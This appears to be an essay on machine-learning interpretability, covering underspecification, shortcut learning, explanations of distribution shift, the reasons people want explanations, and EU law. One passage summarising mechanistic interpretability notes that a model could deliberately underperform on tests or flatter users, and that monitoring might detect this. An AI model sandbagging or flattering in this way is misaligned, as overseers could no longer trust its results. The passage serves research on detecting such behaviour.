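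Even a two-parameter model of an epidemic can be underspecified. In the standard equations, infections grow early on at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.4, D = 5 and β = 0.3, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. The forecasts diverge as fewer people are left to infect, with infections peaking at 15% of the population for the first pair and 30% for the second.

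To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, using the same photographs and procedure. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary photographs held out from training, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The spread was narrower on pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions, at about twice the spread on the ordinary photographs.

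The researchers found similar variation in models closer to practical use:

- Ten models for diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test.
- One hundred versions of the language model BERT identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. The correlation between their associations of gender with occupation and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
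- Fifteen models that predict kidney injury relied to different degrees on the time of day of blood tests, which reflects hospital routine more than the patient's body. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time did equally well on held-out patients.

The kidney result shows how underspecification differs from the problem in the asthma and ink cases. If F* contains a model that ignores the hospital's routine, the developer can choose it without losing any test accuracy, and only needs to know to specify that requirement. In the asthma and ink cases, any correction lowers the test score, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Training 50 more models would not reveal this failure, because they would all share it.

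These experiments used models that are small by present standards. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of copies of a language model trained with different random seeds. Late in training, copies of larger models grew more alike again, while copies of smaller models never did. The copies agreed more on common and grammatical words than on rare and content words. Scale therefore seems to reduce underspecification, though unevenly, and models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still behave differently under new conditions.

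Agreement can also mislead by hiding ambiguity in the request. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses "underspecification" in another sense, to describe programming requests too vague to have a single correct reading. When language models wrote ten programs for each request, all ten behaved identically on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague tasks, depending on the model and the test. The programs often all followed one reading, with nothing to indicate that others existed.

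### Shortcuts

Many of the unwanted models in F* rely on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

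At least three rules would have passed the original test, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. People expect a classifier to use shape, but nothing in the training data specifies this. The two gaps overlap here, since an objective that stated which features should count would have ruled out the shortcut. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped. Photographs of cows usually show grass however many a developer collects, and Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

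The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

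A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that contribute most to an output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The hospital could also be identified from most other regions, so removing the token would not have been enough to hide it. These heatmaps describe only the hospital network and not the pneumonia network, and Zech and colleagues call such methods inexact. They had to look through images themselves to notice that one department's scanners stored pictures with the colours inverted.

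An experiment that controlled how common pneumonia was provided stronger evidence about the pneumonia network. It included 10,000 patients from each of the two sites and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on held-out images from both sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

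The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the held-out test and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In the main comparison, the network trained on both sites did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on either site alone. Pooling the data did not clearly make the network worse, but it produced a test score that greatly overstated its performance elsewhere.

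Some shortcuts still work when a model moves to a new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube that shows up on the X-ray. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

Newer models also take shortcuts. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 openly available vision-language models on questions about diagrams and found that some could identify items about as well without the diagram, by relying on patterns in the wording. *TopoPerception* (2025) describes benchmark questions that can be answered from the text alone. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), conventionally trained image classifiers still relied on hair colour and background, and adding guidance from language during training reduced this reliance. None of these studies measures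 how often the strongest models of late 2026 take such shortcuts.

### Two rules that no test score can separate

Two hypothetical rules decide whether an image shows a tumour. Rule T uses a tag that the scanner prints on the image, and rule L uses the lesion. Half of the patients have a tumour. At the training hospital, doctors send most patients with suspected tumours to one scanner, so its tag helps predict tumours, and each rule is right in 90% of held-out cases. A new hospital assigns patients to scanners at random, so rule T is right only 50% of the time there, while rule L is still right 90% of the time.

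A developer who has only the test scores might as well choose between the rules at random, which gives an expected accuracy of 70% at the new hospital. An explanation of which input each rule uses adds information that the scores lack. With it, a developer who also knows that the tag will lose its meaning chooses L and gets 90%.

Real training would probably produce a mixture of the two rules. If the rules make their mistakes independently, they are right 98.8% of the time when they agree, and the chance of a tumour is 50% when they disagree. A model that outputs these probabilities has an expected squared error of 0.055 on held-out cases, compared with 0.09 for a model that uses L alone and reports 90% confidence, so training would favour the mixture. At the new hospital, the mixture's error rises to 0.174, while L's stays at 0.09. The problem has become structural, because a developer who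 removes the tag has to accept a worse test score to get a model that does better at the new hospital.

The example assumes that the developer knows what each rule reads. For a network with millions of parameters, the developer would need some method to find this out, and the example doesn't show that the available methods can do it. An explanation is also not the only remedy. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a medical model to work in new places, since developers could in principle train on much more varied data or remove the misleading signals beforehand. He doubts that either would succeed alone, because medical data sets are small and contain too many such signals. A hundred labelled images from the new hospital would also expose rule T, if the hospital could get them before relying on it.

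### Explaining the shift itself

Another kind of explanation describes what has changed between training and deployment. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases where an organisation has new inputs but does not yet know the outcomes, as with recent loans. The method weights the old cases so that they match chosen statistics of the new data, such as the share of people in each age band. Many sets of weights would do this, so the method picks the set that changes the old distribution least. The weight of case i is proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)), where Φ(xᵢ) lists the statistics for that case and the method adjusts the numbers ξ until the weighted averages of the old data match the averages of the new data.

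Suppose that 20% of the patients in the original data are over 65, and that a model errs on 20% of them and on 5% of the younger patients, for an overall error rate of 8%. If 60% of the new patients are over 65, each patient over 65 in the original data gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The estimated error rate for the new patients is then 14%, calculated without knowing any of their outcomes.

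To explain the shift, the method repeats the matching with different subsets of the inputs and picks the smallest subset that brings the old data almost as close to the new as any other. If matching age also brings blood pressure and weight into line, age is the explanation. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 292 shifts that they created by splitting data on one feature at a time, so they knew the cause of each. It detected 76.5% of the shifts that increased a model's error and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the harmless ones. Another method detected 79.1% but raised false alarms on 17.8%. In one group of shifts, the new method identified the responsible feature 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the next-best method.

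The method is designed for tables of meaningful inputs rather than images, and its explanations assume that only a few features drive the change. It describes the data, not the model's reasoning. At the hospital with random scanner assignment, such a method could report that the tags had changed, but the staff would still need to know whether their model uses them. If the inputs keep the same distribution while their relation to the outcome changes, every case keeps an equal weight and the method detects nothing. It could have missed the asthma problem for this reason, because only the patients' treatment would have changed.

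## The reasons people give for wanting explanations

A customer who asks a bank why it refused her a loan may want to correct a mistake in her record or find out how to get a loan next year. She is probably not thinking about formal objectives or changing distributions. If every reason for wanting an explanation came from an incomplete objective or a mismatch between training and deployment, she would have nothing to ask once both were fixed. Several researchers have listed the reasons people give, and their lists help to check whether all of them come from these two problems.

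### Lipton's five reasons

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton sorts the motives he found in earlier papers under five headings: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

People use the word "trust" in different ways. If it means confidence that a model will predict well, a high enough test score justifies it, and interpretability has no purpose. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation may produce the feeling whether or not the model deserves it. Trust can also mean confidence that the model will serve the real goal under real conditions. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Someone could trust the forecasts and still doubt that the model accounts for racial bias in its training data, or for its own effect in sending too many officers to some neighbourhoods.

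Finally, trust can mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and two models each misdiagnose 100 of the same 1,000 patients. Model A misdiagnoses the same patients as the doctor, so a clinic would lose no accuracy by letting it decide alone. Model B misdiagnoses 100 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly, so the clinic has a reason to keep the doctor involved. The clinic could tell the two models apart without any explanation, by comparing each model's mistakes with the doctor's. Explanations are more useful when the clinic doubts that a model will suit its real goals and conditions, because the clinic may then have no outcomes to compare.

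One reason Lipton gives is causality, the hope of learning what causes an outcome from a model that learns only associations. For example, a simple regression might show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects. But something unobserved could always have caused both, so interpreting the model gives scientists a hypothesis they still have to test.

Transferability is the ability to carry a skill over to unfamiliar situations. Besides shifting conditions and people who game a model, Lipton mentions adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. The network does well on ordinary test images, so this weakness doesn't show up in its test score.

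Informativeness matters when a person uses the model's output to make a decision. Lipton compares this to a PhD student asking her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student cannot combine his knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if these showed nothing about how the model works.

People worry about whether decisions are fair and ethical when, for example, courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain. Accuracy and AUC give little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race.

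### Sorting by purpose and by person

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) lists four reasons to explain a system, which are to justify its decisions, to control it by finding its faults, to improve it, and to discover something new. Of Lipton's reasons, causality belongs under discovery and fairness mostly under justification. Transferability falls under both control and improvement, because a hospital that suspects its model relies on scanner tags wants first to check for that fault and then to fix it.

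In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort the reasons by who is asking, and define six roles. In a bank's loan system, the creators build the system, the operators are the staff who enter an applicant's details and pass on the answer, and the executors are the senior staff who set the rules for the decision. The applicant is the decision-subject, earlier borrowers whose records went into the training data are data-subjects, and anyone who audits or investigates the system is an examiner. One person can hold several roles, and the researchers debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a model recommends a treatment.

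People want different things from explanations depending on their role. Creators want to improve the performance measure they care about, and executors want to make good decisions by their own standards. Examiners may need to reconstruct an old decision, so the system has to store its explanations or reproduce them exactly, which is difficult if the model keeps learning. Data-subjects may want to know what would happen if they withdrew their data. Deleting a borrower's record immediately changes a nearest-neighbour model, because it compares each new case with the stored ones. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it. Neither Lipton's headings nor the four purposes cover this question, which concerns a person's control over her data.

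Some of these wishes conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a loan applicant may want to know how to lower her risk score, while the lender worries that she will game the system. They suggest that a system's owners give people in different roles access to different explanations.

Langer and colleagues also matched requirements to stakeholders in 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, repeats their point that people want to know, or be able to assess, whether a system meets a requirement. A construction manager who uses software to assess safety risks wants its output to be reliable and wants to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation directly helps only with the second, since describing an unreliable model does not make it more reliable.

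A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need from an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that lists of roles confuse what people need to know with how much they know about machine learning. For example, a system's creators are usually the most expert and need details of individual cases for debugging, but an auditor with much less expertise might want the same details.

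### Reasons for studying the inside of large models

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives it five practical goals: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal mechanisms, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving them, and extracting knowledge from them.

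Monitoring might catch problems that ordinary tests miss. A model could deliberately do badly on a test or tell users what they want to hear, and signs of this might be visible inside the model even when its answers look normal. Modification includes removing hazardous knowledge, though Sharkey and colleagues report that methods which do this by changing a model's internal activity did not yet match other techniques. For prediction, the most ambitious hope is to show that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. This would cover untested situations, but it requires far better methods. Researchers also hope to extract knowledge from systems that outperform human-designed tools, for example at predicting protein structures, because these systems may represent something scientists do not know.

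Most of these goals have older counterparts. Prediction in new situations is close to Lipton's transferability, and extracting knowledge is a form of discovery. Monitoring is different because it may not require an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an alarm could flag an output that a model produced through an abnormal internal process, even if nobody could describe that process.

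### The reasons side by side

The table below groups the reasons by what the person is trying to do. The labels in brackets come from the lists above.

| Reason | What the formal objective leaves out | Who asks | Account that would help | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the model in use (trust, transferability, control, monitor, predict) | Conditions that the training data did not represent | Executors, operators, examiners | Which signals the model depends on | Readers predict where the model will fail, and new cases prove them right |
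| Repairing the model (control, improve, modify) | The cause of an error | Creators | The part of the data or model responsible | The error disappears after the repair, and no new one appears |
| Judging fairness (fair and ethical decisions, justify) | Moral standards that nobody has written out in full | Examiners, decision-subjects | Patterns across groups of people | Reviewers find a bias that experimenters planted |
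| Making a better decision (informativeness) | What the person deciding already knows | Executors | Reasons for one output, or similar past cases | People decide better with the account than with the output alone |
| Learning about the world (causality, discover, extract knowledge) | Causes, and understanding in general | Scientists | General patterns that suggest hypotheses | Experiments confirm the hypotheses |
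| Contesting a decision (fair and ethical decisions, justify) | Mistakes in one person's case, and the grounds for the rule | Decision-subjects | The facts and the rule behind the decision, with reasons for the rule | People get wrong decisions reversed |
| Planning ahead (no separate label) | The person's chance to do better next time | Decision-subjects | What generally brings about the desired outcome | People who follow the advice achieve the outcome, such as repaying a loan |
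| Meeting a legal duty (justify) | The requirements of the law | Deployers, regulators | Whatever the law prescribes | Courts and regulators accept the account |
| Respect (no separate label) | How the institution treats the person | Decision-subjects | Reasons the institution is willing to defend to her | No obvious measure |
| Curiosity (no separate label) | Nothing that bears on the decisions | Anyone | Any true account the person can follow | The person can answer questions about how the model works |

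Most of the checks need people doing the real task. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of their paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this application-grounded evaluation. A cheaper human-grounded test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. A functionally grounded test is cheaper still. It involves no people and scores an explanation by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs it mentions. For tests on real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a comparison with how much an explanation written by a human helps with the same task.

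### Which explanation suits which task

Two people who want an explanation for the same reason may still need different ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesise that what a user needs depends on whether the question is about one decision or a general pattern, which part of the problem is incomplete and how severely, how much time the user has, and how much expertise they have.

A problem formulation may be incomplete in its inputs, constraints, costs or model structure. Suppose a screening program treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Its users need to know how it trades one mistake against the other, and a list of influential inputs would not show this. How much is missing also matters. With the self-driving car, an engineer may or may not have a list of dangerous situations to check.

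Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the role of time by comparing preventing a medical error at the bedside with identifying abusive language on social media. Both tasks require a quick decision about one case, so similar explanations might suit them even though the subjects have little in common. A scientist with a large biological data set, by contrast, may have days to study a model. Expertise also matters because it affects how people group details. A cardiologist may see one familiar pattern where a student sees ten separate findings, so the same explanation can be shorter for the cardiologist than for the student.

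These are hypotheses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a way to test them. Researchers would fill in a grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Statistical analysis could then show which tasks resemble each other and suggest why. A grid of 50 tasks and 20 methods would be expensive to fill because it would require 1,000 experiments in real applications, so they suggest first testing guesses about the important factors on simplified tasks.

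### Would the reasons survive a faultless model?

Suppose everyone knew that a model made the right decision in every case, under all conditions. If a reason for wanting explanations would then disappear, that reason must depend on the possibility that the model makes wrong decisions.

People would no longer want explanations in order to rely on the model, repair it or judge its fairness. Most of the reason for wanting explanations to help with a decision would also disappear, because a doctor could follow the model's recommendation. If the model only predicts survival and the doctor still has to weigh the prediction against what the patient wants, the objective is incomplete in the ordinary sense because it covers only part of the decision.

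A scientist still has a reason to want an explanation when a model's predictions are correct, because correct predictions alone do not give her understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as a case of incompleteness because the objective does not contain knowledge. This broader use of the word covers objectives that omit the explanation itself, as well as those that omit a standard the model's decisions ought to meet. Every demand for an explanation then reveals a gap, because no score based on predictions contains an explanation. This makes the claim that all reasons come from incompleteness true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect a fault in the model. The narrower claim is that people want explanations because the decisions may fall short of an unstated standard or may fail in new conditions. That claim could be false, and the cases most likely to refute it are contesting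 a decision, meeting a legal duty, respect and curiosity.

### Contesting a decision

Suppose a credit agency has recorded a stranger's default under a customer's name. The bank's model has a complete objective and representative training data, and it correctly calculates that a person with this record is a poor risk. If the bank knows that about 1% of records contain such errors, and its test data contain them at the same rate, the model's test score already reflects them. The errors are then a source of measured uncertainty for the bank, not incompleteness. The customer still has good reason to ask for an explanation, because she can correct the record only if she learns that a default counted against her. Her reason depends on the mistake in her own case, not on an incomplete problem formulation or a mismatch between training and deployment.

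Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that lets people contest a decision. It must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if someone does. "You have a default from March 2024" meets the first condition, whereas "your overall profile did not meet our criteria" does not.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more general argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Vredenburgh holds that people have a right when it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and does so without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence an institution's rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. It is weighty in institutions that people cannot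 reasonably avoid and in which others have power over them. Vredenburgh starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Josef K. cannot find out the charge against him or the rules of the court that condemns him. Even if that court convicted only guilty people, they would have had no chance to avoid punishment by obeying its rules. This part of the argument therefore applies even to a model that makes no mistakes.

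Vredenburgh argues that different abilities require different explanations. To challenge a decision or comment on a rule, people need what she calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. To plan ahead, they need a causal explanation of what generally brings about the outcome that the rule rewards. A loan applicant who learns only that a lower debt ratio would have changed the model's output may ask for a higher credit limit. A causal explanation would tell her what helps people repay loans and give her less opportunity to game the score.

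A welfare program in Australia shows how stating a rule simply can expose a fault in it. To detect overpaid benefits, the government estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. A hypothetical seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claim benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. The calculation would assign her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight and make her benefits look like fraud. Anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake without reading the code. Because average income was a poor proxy for actual income, a person contesting the decision would also reveal that the problem was incompletely formulated.

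One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which may be easier to get than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not have known that anything was wrong. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer uses the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy is doubtful. A feature attribution has the same limit, since it shows that the score affected the decision but not why anyone thought it was relevant.

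The reply is only partly convincing. Vredenburgh accepts that many people will not be able to use an explanation on their own and proposes that free experts help them. But a free expert could also have helped other applicants as Behm's father helped him, using only the test result. To address costs, she suggests that institutions describe a complex algorithm by its high-level rules, for instance by building a simpler model that gives similar outputs. But if the simpler model agreed with the original on 95% of 10,000 applicants, the other 500 would receive a rule that does not produce the decision they got, and they may be the ones with most reason to complain.

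In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject most forms of a right to explanation. According to MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important functions. The dispute is largely about whether a right to explanation protects people better than the alternatives. A person might have a strong claim to a fair decision and an effective appeal without a separate claim to an explanation.

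### What European law requires

A company with a legal duty to explain has a reason to do so even if its model is faultless. The European Union's AI Act contains two such duties. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the deployer relied on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

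Neither duty has much practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Article 13 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the timetable in Article 113. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a customer who is refused a loan today probably has no right under Article 86 against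 the bank.

A person affected by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that scholars have disputed whether this amounts to a right to explanation. A commentary published by AlgoSoc suggests that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the privacy law and covers only high-risk systems.

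A company may want explanations simply because the law requires them, but the law's supporters saw that duty as a means to other ends. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers need explanations that let them effectively challenge unfair, discriminatory or wrong decisions. BEUC thus wants explanations both to expose hidden faults and to correct individual mistakes. A company that aims only to comply could satisfy a regulator with a standard letter that helps nobody do either.

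### Respect and curiosity

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whom Vredenburgh cites, asked how the city could defend rating its staff on a measure it could not explain to them.

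Her question can be a demand for accountability, since the model might have been wrong. It can also express the view that an employer owes people its reasons as a matter of respect. If the dismissed teacher has retired, cannot appeal and will never face the model again, Vredenburgh's argument gives her at most a weak claim to an explanation, because she could do little with one. If she still deserves one, the reason must be respect, and that would hold even if the model had judged her correctly. Many people would share the intuition that she does, but it does not support every kind of explanation. The teacher wants reasons that her employer is willing to defend, and a chart of input weights from a model the employer does not understand would be little better than no explanation.

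Curiosity is the clearest exception to the narrow claim. Tomsett and colleagues mention web users who are simply curious why they saw a particular advertisement. These users need not suspect a fault or plan to use the answer. Their curiosity gives developers little reason to accept a less accurate model or an expensive method, but it means that a demand for explanations is not by itself evidence of a gap.

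### What practitioners say they want

Interviews with people who build and use models show which of these reasons they have at work. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with industry practitioners and identifies three roles: model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Their needs varied with their role and with whether the team was planning, building or deploying the model. People in different roles also negotiated over what interpretability should mean for a project, so the reason for an explanation could be a compromise.

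Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on language-processing software in companies and universities, and sorted their motives by Adadi and Berrada's four purposes. Thirteen people had motives sorted under justification, five under control and one under improvement. None had motives sorted under discovery, but the researchers put one person's wish for "knowledge extraction" under justification, so the boundaries between purposes are loose. Seven of the 15 treated explainability as a main requirement in their projects, including work in finance and medicine, and five treated it as an additional feature. The sample is too small to show how common each motive is in the industry.

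Much of what Dhaini and colleagues classify as justification is a desire to win other people's trust. One data scientist said that clients in medicine fear models that give no reasons, and that explanations serve "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". An explanation can produce this feeling of trust without revealing whether the model is sound. Debugging a model requires a correct explanation, but a developer who wants to reassure clients can benefit from a persuasive one even if it is wrong.

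The interviewees named faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning as one of the main qualities of a useful explanation. All 15 used SHAP or LIME, two feature attribution methods that score each word by how the output changes when the method alters the text. Only four considered the methods they used sufficient for their goals. Word scores can help an engineer find a word that misled the model, but they are a poor fit for justification, the most common purpose in the study. Justifying an output also requires explaining why a word should have counted.

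## Why there is no single agreed definition of interpretability

Dhaini and colleagues asked 15 interviewees, ten from industry and five from universities, what they meant by "interpretability" and "explainability". Seven said the two words are interchangeable, and the other eight distinguished between them. Ten described explainability as giving reasons for a model's output regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model's inner workings. Usage varied more among the academics than among the people in industry.

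Definitions also vary in published work, as Zhong (2026) points out in *GFGE*. Some researchers hold that interpretability comes first, because a model whose workings people can see explains its outputs by default. Others hold that an explainable model is always interpretable, but that an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation. Many surveys use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it.

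The choice of definition matters because a model can count as interpretable under one definition but not under another.

### Two broad definitions

The working definition so far has been the ability to explain a model or present it in terms understandable to a human. Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted this definition from a dictionary entry for "interpret". It covers both inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations. It does not define "explain" or "understandable", and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. On its own, the definition excludes very little because it does not specify how accurate an understandable presentation must be.

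*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem it has chosen. An interpretation can therefore fail in several ways. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug helps, even an accurate report of what the model learned will be wrong about the drug. This is a failure of predictive accuracy. If the model has learned the truth but the explanation names the wrong input, the failure is in descriptive accuracy. Finally, a correct account of how genes interact may be irrelevant to a patient who has to choose a treatment.

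This definition is about the world more than the model, so it suits a scientist better than an auditor, who most wants an accurate description of a model that has learned something false. Murdoch and colleagues allow for this by accepting that descriptive accuracy can matter more in an audit. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project would meet the definition even without that allowance, because asthma was associated with lower mortality in the hospital records.

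### Transparency and post hoc explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton notes that many papers call models interpretable without defining the word. After reading them, he concludes that people use the word for several distinct ideas and don't share an unwritten definition. He sorts these ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what other information people can get from a trained model. Transparency has three levels: simulatability, which applies to the whole model; decomposability, which applies to its parts; and algorithmic transparency, which applies to its training procedure.

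A small invented example helps to tell them apart. A clinic runs two tests for the same infection and wants to repeat them whenever the results disagree. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. A neural network with two hidden units can make the decision:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

If only one test is positive, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1 and the clinic repeats the tests. If both are positive, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. If both are negative, h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0.

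A model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The two-test network is easily simulatable. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is not, because even though it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, a person spending five seconds per input would need almost 14 hours for one prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

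Decision trees show a further ambiguity. A tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million end points. A person can follow a single prediction through the 20 questions but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work needed for a single prediction.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The two-test network also meets this definition, because h₁ counts the positive results and h₂ is 1 only when both are positive. The linear model meets it if its 10,000 inputs are familiar measurements, but not if engineers built them with complicated formulas. In one case from Lipton's own research, linear models approached the performance of neural networks only with heavily engineered inputs of this kind.

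Even familiar inputs can have misleading weights. Lipton mentions that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes age. As an invented example, suppose vaccination halves the risk of flu from 20% to 10% among old people and from 2% to 1% among young people. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, as are 200 of 1,000 young people. Overall, 8.2% of the vaccinated catch flu and 5.6% of the unvaccinated. A linear model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader who interpreted that weight as a causal effect would think the vaccine causes flu.

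Murdoch and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard University. Harvard's own researchers had fitted a logistic regression in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a statistically significant weight of −0.418. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis to argue that Harvard used race unfairly. When Harvard's expert added other variables, the effect of race was no longer significant. Both models were of a type that people routinely call interpretable, but Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed because the weights in such models establish association at best.

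Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. By this standard, the linear model with 10,000 inputs is the more transparent of the two, although it takes hours to simulate.

Post hoc explanations include verbal accounts, pictures of what a network has learned, and examples of similar cases. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post hoc sense, since nobody can read how a brain reaches a decision, and the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that explains it. Human decision-makers therefore fail any definition that requires transparency. They meet a definition that accepts post hoc explanations, but that definition also accepts their rationalisations. Lipton's example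 is university admissions, where officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have disguised racial or gender discrimination.

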